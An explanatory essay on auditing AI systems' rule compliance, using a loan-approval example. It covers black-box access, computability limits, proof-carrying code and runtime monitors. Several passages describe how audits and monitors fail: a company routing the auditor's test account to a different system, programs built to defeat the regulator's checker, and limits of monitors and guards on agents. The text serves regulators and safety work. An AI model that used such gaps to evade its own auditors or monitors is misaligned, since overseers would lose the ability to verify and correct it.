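# Checking an AI system's compliance without trusting the company's interface: what can be decided, and what must be taken on trust

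## What does it mean to check a rule on a system someone else runs?

An AI audit checks whether an AI system meets criteria set beforehand in a statute, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list audit duties in the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act, in Canadian rules on automated decisions and in a New York City law on hiring software. An inspector who tests a car for a transport agency has the car itself, but a regulator of AI usually has only an interface, a channel for sending inputs to the system and receiving its outputs. The system runs on the company's computers, and the company usually runs the interface as well.

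### A lender and four rules

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to approve or refuse loan applications, which applicants submit through a form on the lender's website. A regulator, using a test account that the lender set up for it, has to judge whether the system obeys four rules.

| Kind of rule | The lender's rule | What has to be true of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Never rule | Never disclose an applicant's data | For every input and every time *t*, the output up to *t* discloses no applicant's data |
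| Comparison rule | Decide alike when a protected attribute is swapped | For every application *x*, the decision on *x* equals the decision on *x′*, which differs from *x* only in the protected attribute |
| Eventual rule | Eventually answer every applicant | For every application *x* there is a time *t* by which the system has answered *x* |
| Rate rule | Keep approval rates close across groups | For any two groups, the approval rates differ by at most five percentage points |

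All four are behavioural properties, meaning conditions on what a system does (its outputs for its inputs), whatever its code looks like.

Textbooks call a never rule a safety property. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives a similar example from finance, a ban on processing transactions above $10,000 without human authorization. It also gives an example of an eventual rule, that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. A company that pays months later still complies. The lender's eventual rule also sets no deadline, so a system that has been silent for a year has not yet broken it.

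A rule's wording doesn't reliably show what kind of rule it is. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) point out in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* that a requirement that forbids "doing nothing" is really an obligation to do something. Similarly, "never leave an applicant without an answer" is an eventual rule, even though it begins with "never".

A comparison rule relates the outputs for two or more inputs, so no single decision can break it, and the evidence against the lender is always a pair of applications. A rate rule concerns frequencies over a population, so whether the lender meets it depends on who applies as well as on what the system does. The lender can obey either rule while breaking the other. It may give both applications in every swapped pair the same decision and still approve one group far more often, because incomes differ between the groups. Or it may equalize approval rates by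 setting a lower income threshold for one group, which breaks the comparison rule.

### Decidable and confirmable

Suppose the regulator may run the lender's system for as long as it likes, and wants to know whether the system answers application 17 within sixty seconds. The regulator submits the application, waits sixty seconds and reports whether an answer came. A question like this is decidable, which means that some procedure always stops and gives the right yes or no for every system in the class considered.

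Without a time limit, the question becomes whether the system ever answers application 17. If it does, the regulator will eventually see the answer, but if it doesn't, no amount of waiting will justify concluding that it never will. This question is confirmable (textbooks say semi-decidable): some procedure eventually outputs yes whenever yes is correct and never outputs it wrongly, but may run forever otherwise. Reading the code doesn't solve the problem in general, because Turing's halting theorem rules out a procedure that decides such questions for all programs.

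Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates this with two household examples. Waiting can confirm that a kettle boils, but not that it never will. Similarly, a smoke alarm's ringing is conclusive, but its silence is not. The paper connects confirmable claims to certificates, which are finite pieces of evidence that a terminating procedure can check. For example, if a program performs a forbidden action, the number of steps it takes to get there is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and look. Checking a certificate always ends, although the search for one may never end.

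"Decidable" and "confirmable" differ in whether a check is guaranteed to stop, not in how long it takes, so a decidable question may still take longer to answer than any regulator has. "Confirmable" also applies separately to breaking a rule and to obeying it. A disclosed bank statement, together with the input that produced it, confirms that the lender broke the never rule, but this doesn't settle whether anything could confirm that the lender obeys it.

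### What the regulator can reach

An auditor with black-box access can only put questions to a system and see its answers. An auditor with white-box access can also read and run the system's code and weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. Cen and Alur compare the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the white-box auditor to someone who may also inspect every component.

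Papers differ on how much white-box access includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to retrain the model on new data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds the training data and the whole pipeline that produced the model. The narrower definition is enough for rules about behaviour, because the code and weights determine what the system does, and its history matters only as a clue. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels as cumulative, so an auditor with white-box access can do everything that a black-box auditor can.

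Regulators tend to have only black-box access, the lowest level. *AI Forensics* uses an external regulator, brought in after something has gone wrong, as its standard example of a black-box investigator. Deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that even this depends on the developer's discretion.

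Sometimes the regulator works on an approximate model, which agrees with the real system only up to some error. The lender might hand over a copy or last year's version, or the regulator might build an imitation from the answers it has collected. Software testers have long built such imitations, but *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) says that nobody can be sure a model learned this way is correct without strong assumptions, which are typically unrealistic. The paper's example is a size bound, a known upper limit on the hidden system's complexity, in this case on the number of internal states it can have.

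### The indistinguishability principle

Whichever of these routes a regulator uses, observations settle a question about a system only if the answer is the same for any two systems that the regulator still considers possible and that would produce the same observations.

To state it exactly, let *C* be the set of systems that the regulator still considers possible. For each system *S* in *C*, let obs(*S*) be the complete record that the regulator would end up with if *S* were the system in front of it, and let *R*(*S*) be yes or no according to whether *S* obeys the rule. A verdict method is a function *v* from records to yes or no. It is correct on *C* if *v*(obs(*S*)) = *R*(*S*) for every *S* in *C*. Then:

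> A correct verdict method exists if and only if *C* contains no two systems *S* and *T* with obs(*S*) = obs(*T*) and *R*(*S*) ≠ *R*(*T*).

If *C* contains two such systems, the method receives the same record from both, so it returns the same verdict for both and is wrong about one of them. If *C* contains no such pair, the answer is the same for every system in *C* that could have produced a given record, so *v* can return that answer.

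Torabi Dashti and Basin build their theory of software testing on this idea, which they call the indistinguishability condition. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove the two-way version for a guard that decides whether an AI agent may act. Their example is an app that helps a woman renew her passport. The service that the guard consults returns the same message whether or not she has edited her form since the last check. Marking the form as ready is right in one case and wrong in the other, so no guard that relies only on that service can be right in both. Adding a second service that reports edits solves the problem, but more computation on the first service's message would not.

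A regulator cannot tell apart two systems that answer every question alike, even if it chooses each question in light of earlier answers, because both systems will lead it to ask the same questions. Randomizing does not help either. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers an auditor who can approve an update to an AI agent, block it, or abstain. Suppose the update is safe in one possible world and harmful in another, but the audit records are identical. The auditor then approves with the same probability *p* in both worlds, blocks with the same probability *q*, and abstains with the same probability *r*. The error rate is *p* in the harmful world, where approving is wrong, and *q* in the safe world, where blocking is wrong. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, at least one of these error rates is (1 − *r*)/2 or more. An auditor who abstains a fifth of the time is therefore wrong at least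 40% of the time in one of the worlds.

Behera and Payal also built 272 such pairs in simulation and ran nine audit procedures on them. Each procedure gave the same decisions for both members of every pair, which was almost inevitable because the two had identical records by design. The simulation does not estimate how often such pairs occur in real audits.

A small version of the lender's comparison rule illustrates the principle. If the application form has only four yes/no boxes, one of them for the protected attribute, there are 16 possible applications. A system that always approves or always denies each one is one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible systems. The applications form eight pairs that differ only in the protected attribute. A system obeys the rule if it makes the same decision on both applications in every pair, and 2⁸ = 256 systems do.

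Suppose the regulator submits 15 of the 16 applications, and the seven complete pairs all match. These 15 are its audit set, the inputs whose outputs it uses to reach a verdict. Two systems are still possible, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it, and they differ only on the application the regulator did not submit. The regulator therefore can't tell whether the system complies. If one of the seven pairs had not matched, the regulator could have stopped there, because every system still possible would break the rule. A form with forty such boxes has about a trillion possible applications.

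### How the set of possible systems changes

Audits differ mainly in the set *C*. Suppose the regulator learns from a source it trusts that the lender's system never reads the protected box. Then *C* contains only the 256 obedient systems, and the regulator can give its verdict without asking anything.

The example also relied on the lender's system being fixed. Torabi Dashti and Basin treat an assumption as the set of systems that satisfy it, and they look most closely at the assumption that a system always gives the same output for the same input. Under that assumption, one refusal proves that the lender's system does not approve a given application, but without it, the system might approve the same application on the next attempt. They add that questions alone can never establish this assumption, so a tester should either justify it by looking inside the system or report it as untested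 alongside the result.

Making *C* too large has different consequences from making it too small. Alglave and Cousot study the most permissive guard that never wrongly accepts. This guard accepts only when every possible world behind the observation passes, so enlarging the set of possible worlds can only remove acceptances. A regulator that follows the same policy may therefore withhold approval it could have given if it considers too many systems possible, or approve a system that breaks the rule if it considers too few.

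Access, evidence and doubt all change *C*, the set of systems that the one being checked could be. White-box access reduces *C* to a single system. A size bound removes every system above the bound, and an approximate model with a known error leaves only the systems within that error of it. Doubt about where the answers came from adds systems back to *C*. Cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the answers removes systems again, as does an attestation, which is a signed statement, usually from secure hardware, of which program ran on which data.

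Collecting more answers of the same kind may not rule out any more hypotheses about the system. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes finite observations as narrowing the hypotheses only to a class whose members all look the same in those observations. To narrow the class further, the regulator needs an observation on which its members differ.

If the checker has the system's code, *C* has one member, and the principle no longer rules out a correct verdict. But the principle guarantees only that a correct verdict method exists as a function, and there may be no procedure that computes it. Pérez-Acle calls this remaining obstacle computational rather than informational. The number of systems considered also matters here, because a procedure has to be right for all of them. The requirement is weaker for a narrower class, such as programs with a time limit.

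### Too few answers, and answers from the wrong system

In the sixteen-application example, every answer was genuine and came from the system that decides on real loans. The regulator's only problem was that it had too few answers. A faithful interface is one that gives the answers the deployed system would give to ordinary users. The definition of black-box access does not guarantee that the interface is faithful.

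The company's staff decide which program sits behind an auditor's test account, and discussions of auditing can overlook this. Cen and Alur contrast AI systems with human hiring staff, who can misreport their preferences to an auditor, and conclude that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That conclusion holds if the auditor's questions reach the deployed system.

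The system an evaluator tests can behave differently from the one the public uses, even if the company does not intend to mislead anyone. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the public chat page and the API, the channel that other software uses to call a model and that evaluators often use to test it. They used fresh browser sessions and submitted each prompt to both within seconds. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were more consistent from one run to the next. Adjusting the settings that the companies expose did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not generally disclose which exact version of a model serves the chat page, so part of the difference may come from comparing different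 models. That explanation would not solve the problem for a regulator, which would not know the version either.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking a company's audit API against its public interface, since the two may disagree. This relies on the company not tailoring the public interface to the auditor, but a company that controls the answers may do so.

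An interface that may be unfaithful enlarges *C*, because each possibility is now a pair of systems, one that answers the regulator and one that decides on loans. Suppose the regulator submits all 16 applications possible on the short form. If the interface is faithful, only one system remains and the comparison rule is settled. If the lender may have put a different system behind the test account, the answers identify that system completely but leave all 65,536 candidates for the one that applicants meet. Repeating the questions through the same account would not reduce that number, but evidence that ties the account to the deployed system would. If the regulator had asked only fifteen questions and found seven matching pairs, the same evidence would cut the candidates to two, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it, and the regulator would still need the sixteenth answer to tell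 which is deployed.

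## Which rules can be decided when the code is open and trusted?

Suppose the lender hands over its full source code, and the regulator knows that this code makes the real decisions. The regulator also has unlimited computing time and memory. Only one system is now possible, so the indistinguishability principle no longer prevents a verdict. But the regulator supervises many lenders, and it would like one procedure that can decide from any lender's code whether the system obeys a given rule. No such procedure exists if the rule concerns behaviour and some systems obey it while others break it.

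This assumes that lenders write their systems in a general-purpose programming language and that programs have unlimited running time and memory. Real computers limit both, so many of these questions are decidable in principle, although finding an answer may take too long to be feasible.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

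The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a procedure, *D*, exists. Programs are text, so we can number them and give a program its own number as input. Let *G* be a program that, on input *n*, uses *D* to check whether program *n* halts on input *n*. *G* then runs forever if *D* outputs yes and stops if *D* outputs no. *G* also has a number, say *g*. When *G* is given *g* as input, it runs forever if *D* outputs that it halts, and stops if *D* outputs that it doesn't. *D* is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

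If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting, but no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one could, we could run it alongside any program until either the program stopped or the procedure confirmed that it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

### A program that breaks the rule only if a computation ends

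Computer scientists extend this result to the lender's rules by reduction, which means showing that a method for checking a rule would also solve the halting problem. The never rule, for example, forbids disclosing an applicant's data. For any program *M* and any input *w*, we can build a loan system that works as follows.

1. The system runs *M* on *w* internally, where nobody outside can see it.
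2. If that computation ends, the system publishes an applicant's bank statement.
3. If the computation never ends, the system never reaches the publishing step and discloses nothing.

We can build this system without knowing whether *M* halts on *w*, because we only have to copy *M* and *w* into a template. The system breaks the rule if *M* halts on *w* and obeys it otherwise. A procedure that decided the never rule for every loan system would therefore decide halting, so no such procedure exists. The system could still look normal from outside, processing loan applications as usual and running one step of *M* between applications.

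*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with harm to humans in place of disclosure. Its program runs an arbitrary computation and then executes an explicit harmful operation.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof changes the template slightly. Suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and choose any program *Q* that has it. Build a program that first runs *M* on *w* and, if that halts, behaves exactly like *Q*. This new program has the property if *M* halts on *w*. Otherwise it runs forever without output and lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore decide halting. If a program that runs forever without output has the property,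 the same argument applies to the property's opposite.

The theorem covers what a program does, so a rule about the program's text may still be decidable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of whether a machine has exactly *n* internal states, which one can decide by counting them. A regulator can also decide whether a lender's code contains an instruction that reads the protected box on the application form. If the code has no such instruction and no other way to access the box, the system obeys the comparison rule. But code that does read the box may obey the rule too, so the textual test cannot replace the behavioural one.

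### Obeying and breaking are separate questions

Undecidable rules can differ in a way that matters to a regulator. Pérez-Acle shows the difference by asking separately whether evidence can confirm that a program breaks a rule and whether it can confirm that a program obeys it. In the paper's setting, a gatekeeper reads an AI-written program's code before it runs and has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Every program a rulebook covers must have a certificate. Such a rulebook can cover a set of programs exactly when evidence can confirm membership for every program in the set.

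Breaking a never rule is confirmable, because a regulator who runs the system on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find any disclosure. In the construction above, confirming that the system obeys the rule would mean confirming that *M* runs forever, so obeying is not confirmable.

For the comparison rule, neither side is confirmable. Pérez-Acle proves this for a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same output for both values of a secret bit. The lender's protected attribute can play the part of that bit. Two loan systems show what goes wrong:

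- One system stays silent while it runs *M*, and if *M* halts, it approves applicants who left the protected box empty and refuses those who ticked it. It obeys the rule exactly when *M* runs forever, so obeying is not confirmable.
- Another system approves applicants with an empty box at once, but for those who ticked it, it runs *M* first and approves them only if *M* halts. If *M* runs forever, one applicant has a loan and an otherwise identical applicant waits forever. This system breaks the rule exactly when *M* runs forever, so breaking is not confirmable.

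Two opposite decisions on a matched pair would still prove a violation. Pairs with a missing decision are the problem, because nobody can tell whether the decision is late or will never come.

No general method can confirm every case of compliance with the eventual rule, that every applicant gets an answer sooner or later, and none can confirm every violation either. Suppose that, for application number *n*, a system runs *M* for *n* steps, then answers if *M* has not yet halted and loops forever if it has. Everyone gets an answer if *M* runs forever, but if *M* halts at step 5,000, nobody from application 5,000 onward does. Confirming that this system complies would therefore confirm that *M* runs forever. Confirming a violation is just as hard for a system that runs *M* to the end before answering anyone, because that system breaks the rule only if *M* runs forever.

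The comparison and eventual rules are harder than the never rule because of their logical form. A system obeys the never rule if, *for every* time *t*, it has disclosed nothing by *t*. It obeys the eventual rule if, *for every* application *n*, *there is* a time *t* by which it has answered *n*. A hypothetical device that answered every halting question would settle the never rule, since the regulator could ask it whether a program that searches for a disclosure ever stops. Pérez-Acle proves that this device would still not settle the other two rules. They would require a stronger device that answers halting questions about machines equipped with the first one. Randomness doesn't help either, because any randomized procedure that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program can be turned into a deterministic procedure that is always right.

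### What a finite record can settle

One theorem accounts for all of these cases. Call a list of what a program has visibly done so far, on finitely many inputs, a finite record. Then, in the terms used here, Pérez-Acle proves:

> Obeying a behavioural rule is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list finite records such that a program obeys the rule exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them. The same condition applies to breaking the rule, with "breaks" in place of "obeys".

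A finite record is enough to establish that a system published a bank statement, and nothing the system does later can undo that. Other claims may not be settled this way, for either of two reasons. Later behaviour may overturn the verdict, as when a system that has disclosed nothing so far discloses something tomorrow. Or the verdict may depend on an infinite amount of behaviour, as with a promise to answer every applicant, when any finite record covers only some of them.

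The silent program either satisfies or breaks any given behavioural rule. It follows from the theorem that if the silent program satisfies the rule, no general method can confirm compliance, and if it breaks the rule, no general method can confirm violations, because a program that has done nothing yet might still do anything.

This also settles the lender's rate rule. For a fixed, finite list of applicants, a group's approval rate is the share of its applicants whom the system approves. The silent program approves nobody, so every group has a rate of zero and the rule holds. Obeying the rule is therefore not confirmable. Breaking it isn't confirmable either, because later approvals may close a gap between two groups.

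If the system is guaranteed to answer every application, the regulator can go through the matched pairs one after another, wait for both decisions and compare them, so it can confirm any violation of the comparison rule. It still cannot confirm compliance if there is no limit to the number of possible applications. A system built around *M* shows why. When it receives application *n*, it runs *M* for *n* steps, then refuses if *M* has halted and the applicant ticked the protected box, and approves otherwise. This system always answers, and it treats both applications in every pair alike exactly when *M* runs forever.

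| Rule | With no guarantee that answers arrive | If every answer is sure to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose data | Breaking is confirmable, obeying is not | The same |
| Decide alike when the protected attribute is swapped | Neither is confirmable | Breaking is confirmable, obeying is not |
| Eventually answer every applicant | Neither is confirmable | The system obeys by assumption |
| Keep approval rates close, for a fixed list of applicants | Neither is confirmable | Decidable |

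Every row of the table except the last allows for unlimited possible applications. If there were finitely many applications and the system were certain to answer each one, the comparison rule would be decidable too.

Pérez-Acle uses the theorem to advise rule-writers that, if compliance has to be provable by evidence, they should require something the program visibly does. "Publish a signed attestation before acting" is such a requirement, and one run can establish compliance with it. But a regulator that cares about leaked bank statements gains little from proof that the lender's system signed an attestation first.

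### Programs that a rulebook cannot clear

An uncheckable program can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture dates from 1742 and was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. *Goldbach's conjecture* (The Irish Times, 2021) explains that a finite search would disprove the conjecture if it were false, but checking case after case can never prove it. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, the program ran for up to a million steps without performing the forbidden action. A control program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million performed it at step 1,001.

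A program like this can become certifiable without any change to its code. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, has an equivalent form that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. Until November 2026, a program that disclosed data on finding such a refutation was in the same position as the Goldbach program. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis in code for Lean, software that checks every logical step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This gave the program its certificate.

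For any fixed rulebook, however, there is a compliant program that it will never clear. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. Let *q* be a program that searches through all possible certificates for one that the rulebook would accept as proof that *q* is safe. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.) If *q* finds such a certificate, it performs the forbidden action. Suppose the rulebook is sound, meaning that it never clears a program that breaks the rule. If it accepted a certificate for *q*, then *q* would find that certificate and break the rule, so a sound rulebook accepts none. The search therefore never ends, and *q* complies with the rule even though the rulebook never clears it.

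The program *q* consists of the rulebook's checker and a fixed wrapper, so a rulebook with a checker of *n* bits omits a compliant program of *n* bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built *q* for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added fewer than 950 characters each time. Adding *q* to the rulebook as a special case doesn't make the rulebook complete, because the new version omits another compliant program.

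Despite this result, a rulebook can certify programs of any length, for example by certifying every program whose text contains no disclosing instruction. But it will always fail to certify some compliant program that is not much longer than the rulebook's checker.

### What the theorems mean for AI systems

Several papers apply these results to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can compute whether a superintelligent machine is safe to let out of confinement. They assume that such a machine could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so predicting whether it does harm would require solving the halting problem. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, applies the argument to law and concludes that neither a developer nor a regulator has a procedure that determines in advance, for all AI systems and all allowed inputs, whether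 the output will conform to an ethical norm. Brennan also doubts that existing legal liability can make up for the lack of such a procedure. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suppose that a perfect "judge" already exists, a function that marks each output as acceptable or not. They show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

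A regulator has a particular system to check, and an undecidability theorem about all programs does not logically rule out deciding whether that one complies. For one system and one rule, the answer is yes or no, so either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, but the regulator still has to find out which. All three papers allow for decidable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues state that undecidability means only that *not every* program is predictable, Brennan accepts that some cases are decidable, and Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary".

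The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues partly applies to a single machine that will run any program a user gives it. Predicting that machine's behaviour on each possible input is undecidable, even though the machine never changes. But if the harmful operation is among the things it can run, we can easily tell that it could do harm. A system that scores loan forms doesn't run programs that applicants send in, so the argument gives no reason to think its behaviour is unpredictable.

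Fox also argues, against Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem doesn't cover every trait people might want in a machine. The objection is correct for traits that concern how a machine works, but it doesn't apply to rules about disclosures or loan decisions, because those concern what the machine does.

How often the problem arises depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs and simulated them to see whether they performed a forbidden action. Among the programs whose status the simulation could settle, about 1.6% were unsafe, and all of these performed the action within 128 steps. The programs were random strings of instructions, so the results are weak evidence about commercial software, but they do suggest that the hard cases are mostly ones that somebody constructs. This is a problem for a regulator that promises to judge whatever companies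 submit, because a company that wants to hide a violation can write its program with the regulator's method in mind.

A verdict on a self-modifying system's current code may not hold after the system changes that code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models self-modification as a computable function that turns a program's code into the code of its successor. The paper proves that, for some such functions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the program and its successor both comply with the rule or both break it, as opposed to one complying and the other not. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of matching one's successor in this way.

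Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion that does not follow: even if today's version is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, so only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. In the paper's own example, the rule is that a program must answer every input, and the modification turns each program into one that answers at most the input 0. Every successor therefore breaks the rule, so predicting "no" is always correct and requires no computation. The difficulty is in telling whether the *current* program obeys the rule, which the stronger conclusion assumes is known. A system can also stay safe while it changes. If every modification leaves in place a verified filter that blocks disclosures, the never rule will still hold however the rest of the system changes.

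### Admitting some systems without judging all of them

A regulator rarely needs a correct verdict on every conceivable program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gatekeeper *must* admit, *O*, from the larger set that it *may* admit, *P*, which contains every program that obeys the rule. The gatekeeper meets all its duties if the set it actually admits, *A*, satisfies

> *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

*A* contains every applicant the gatekeeper must admit and none that breaks the rule. If some decidable set fits between *O* and *P*, the gatekeeper can always reach a decision. If only a confirmable set fits, the gatekeeper can eventually admit every applicant it must, but it may never reach a decision on some of the others.

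Legislators influence whether such a set exists, because they choose *O*. A statute that entitles every compliant lender to a licence makes *O* equal to *P*, and then no checkable list works for the lender's never rule. A statute that entitles only lenders whose systems follow an approved design may leave plenty of room for such a list. Linux handles small add-on programs for its core this way. Its verifier admits the ones it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

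A simple list can exclude many good systems. Pérez-Acle measured how many on millions of tiny machines with three to five internal states, using the crudest possible test for a never rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The test never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For the confidentiality rule, the share of safe machines admitted by a similarly crude test fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful tests would admit more of the safe machines.

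Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from a finite set of components and operations that have been proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof that it has the property. Finishing in finite time suits this method because a finite sequence of steps that each finish will also finish. Preventing disclosure is harder because components that disclose nothing alone can do so together. For example, one component might turn account numbers into reference codes and another might print reference codes. The proof therefore has to cover the combinations as well as the parts.

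Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. The judge inspects each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. This guarantees compliance without any analysis of the model, provided that the model always finishes and that someone can write the judge. To ensure that the model finishes, they would force every system to halt after a set number of steps. They go too far in saying that this also makes other properties of the system decidable, which is true only if the system has finitely many possible inputs. The loan system that always answers, discussed earlier, is a counterexample with unlimited inputs.

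### Making the company supply the proof

Checking a proof always ends, so a regulator can require the company to find one and submit it with its system. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. The regulator then runs only the checker and refuses a licence to any system without a valid proof.

The omission result still holds, since some compliant programs will have no acceptable proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a serious sacrifice, because an AI system would have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The loss looks smaller for the lender. The company chooses which program to submit and can redesign it until it can prove the program safe, and a loan system has no need to rely on unsolved mathematical problems such as Goldbach's conjecture.

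The regulator doesn't have to understand the proof, either. Lean checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge admits to not yet fully understanding the parts that Claude worked out. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) points out that a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The lender's regulator would likewise have to confirm that the formal version of "never disclose an applicant's data" matches the intended rule. If it covers bank statements but omits salaries, a system that leaks salaries can still have a flawless proof.

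### Enforcing a rule while the system runs

A regulator can also give up on predicting what the system will do and insist on a mechanism that stops violations as they are about to happen. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare three ways to enforce a policy on an untrusted program:

- *Static analysis* accepts or rejects the program before it runs. It can enforce exactly the decidable policies. Trial runs count as static analysis too, as long as they are sure to end in a yes or a no.
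- *Execution monitoring* watches the program's steps and intervenes when the next one would break the policy.
- *Program rewriting* changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy.

Monitoring can enforce many "never" rules that static analysis cannot, because a monitor has to check only the next step, not the whole future. Nobody knows whether the Goldbach program will ever reach its disclosing instruction, but the regulator doesn't need to know, because the monitor will block that instruction if the program reaches it.

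A monitor must be able to recognize a forbidden step before it happens, and earlier work overlooked part of what that requires. Fred Schneider and Mahesh Viswanathan had each described the class of policies that monitors can enforce, but Hamlen and colleagues found that the resulting class included some policies that no monitor can enforce. The correct class contains only those policies that program rewriting can also enforce. Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms that fail because they cannot observe the relevant events, which more computing power would not fix, from those that observe the events but lack the computing power to act in time.

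A monitor has no point at which to intervene on an eventual rule, because the system is never about to break it. An operator could have the monitor send a default answer after thirty days, but that replaces the rule with one that has a deadline. The comparison rule is hard to monitor because two decisions can violate it together even though each looks acceptable on its own. Rewriting can deal with this. If the lender's software blanks out the protected box before the application reaches the decision system, that system receives identical applications for both members of a pair. As long as it always gives the same output for the same input, it must decide them alike, and nobody has to analyse how it decides.

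All these guarantees apply only while the monitor or rewritten code is running, so the regulator needs to know that the lender has installed it and left it on. Similarly, Alglave and Cousot's proof that their guard makes an AI agent obey the policy requires the event records to match what the agent's components actually returned. Even then, the guard can block only the agent's own actions, not what users do.

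## Do the limits apply to neural networks, which are finite?

The undecidability theorems assume that programs have unlimited time and memory, but a trained neural network has neither. Its weights no longer change, it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and it accepts inputs only up to a maximum length. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each one after a known number of steps. If the network writes text, this holds as long as the length of its answers is capped. A regulator who holds the weights could run the network on every possible input, record the outputs and check the record against any rule about behaviour, so every such rule is decidable for networks of this kind.

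### When trying every input is possible

Checking every possible input works for a short form. The loan form with forty yes/no boxes has about a trillion possible applications, and a computer that scored a million per second would score them all in under two weeks.

Now suppose the lender adds a box for free text and uses a language model to read it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer running since the Big Bang at a billion prompts per second would have checked fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Even with one such computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, the total would be fewer than 10¹⁰⁷.

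The regulator needs a method that reaches the right verdict without trying everything, so the question is how long such a method must take.

### Checking programs under a time limit

For general programs, Pérez-Acle gives an answer that does not depend on how clever the method is. Change the never rule to "disclose nothing in the first *T* steps". Running the program for *T* steps decides this version. Suppose somebody offers a faster checker, *D*, that reads the code and is always right. Then we can write a program that does the following:

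1. It runs *D* on its own code, with the time limit *T*, and shows nothing to the outside.
2. If *D* outputs "permitted", it discloses a bank statement.
3. If *D* outputs "forbidden", it does nothing.

If *D* finishes early enough to leave time for the disclosure, its verdict is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore use up about the whole limit on this program. More exactly, if *t* is the time that *D* takes on the program, then

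> *c* · (*t* + *ℓ*) ≥ *T* − *c*₀,

where *ℓ* is the length of *D*'s input, *c* is a constant that depends on *D*, and *c*₀ is another constant. (This form assumes that one program can simulate another with only a constant-factor slowdown.) The program itself is short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in *T*.

Finite memory makes the original never rule decidable, but checking it can still take too many steps to be practical. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2*ᵐ* different states, so if it has disclosed nothing after 2*ᵐ* steps, it has started to repeat itself and will never disclose anything. Checking the rule therefore amounts to checking it with a time limit of *T* = 2*ᵐ*, which, by the theorem, takes about 2*ᵐ* steps in the worst case. For 300 bits of memory, that is already about 10⁹⁰ steps. Pérez-Acle also proves that the checker needs about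 as much memory as the programs it judges, or more.

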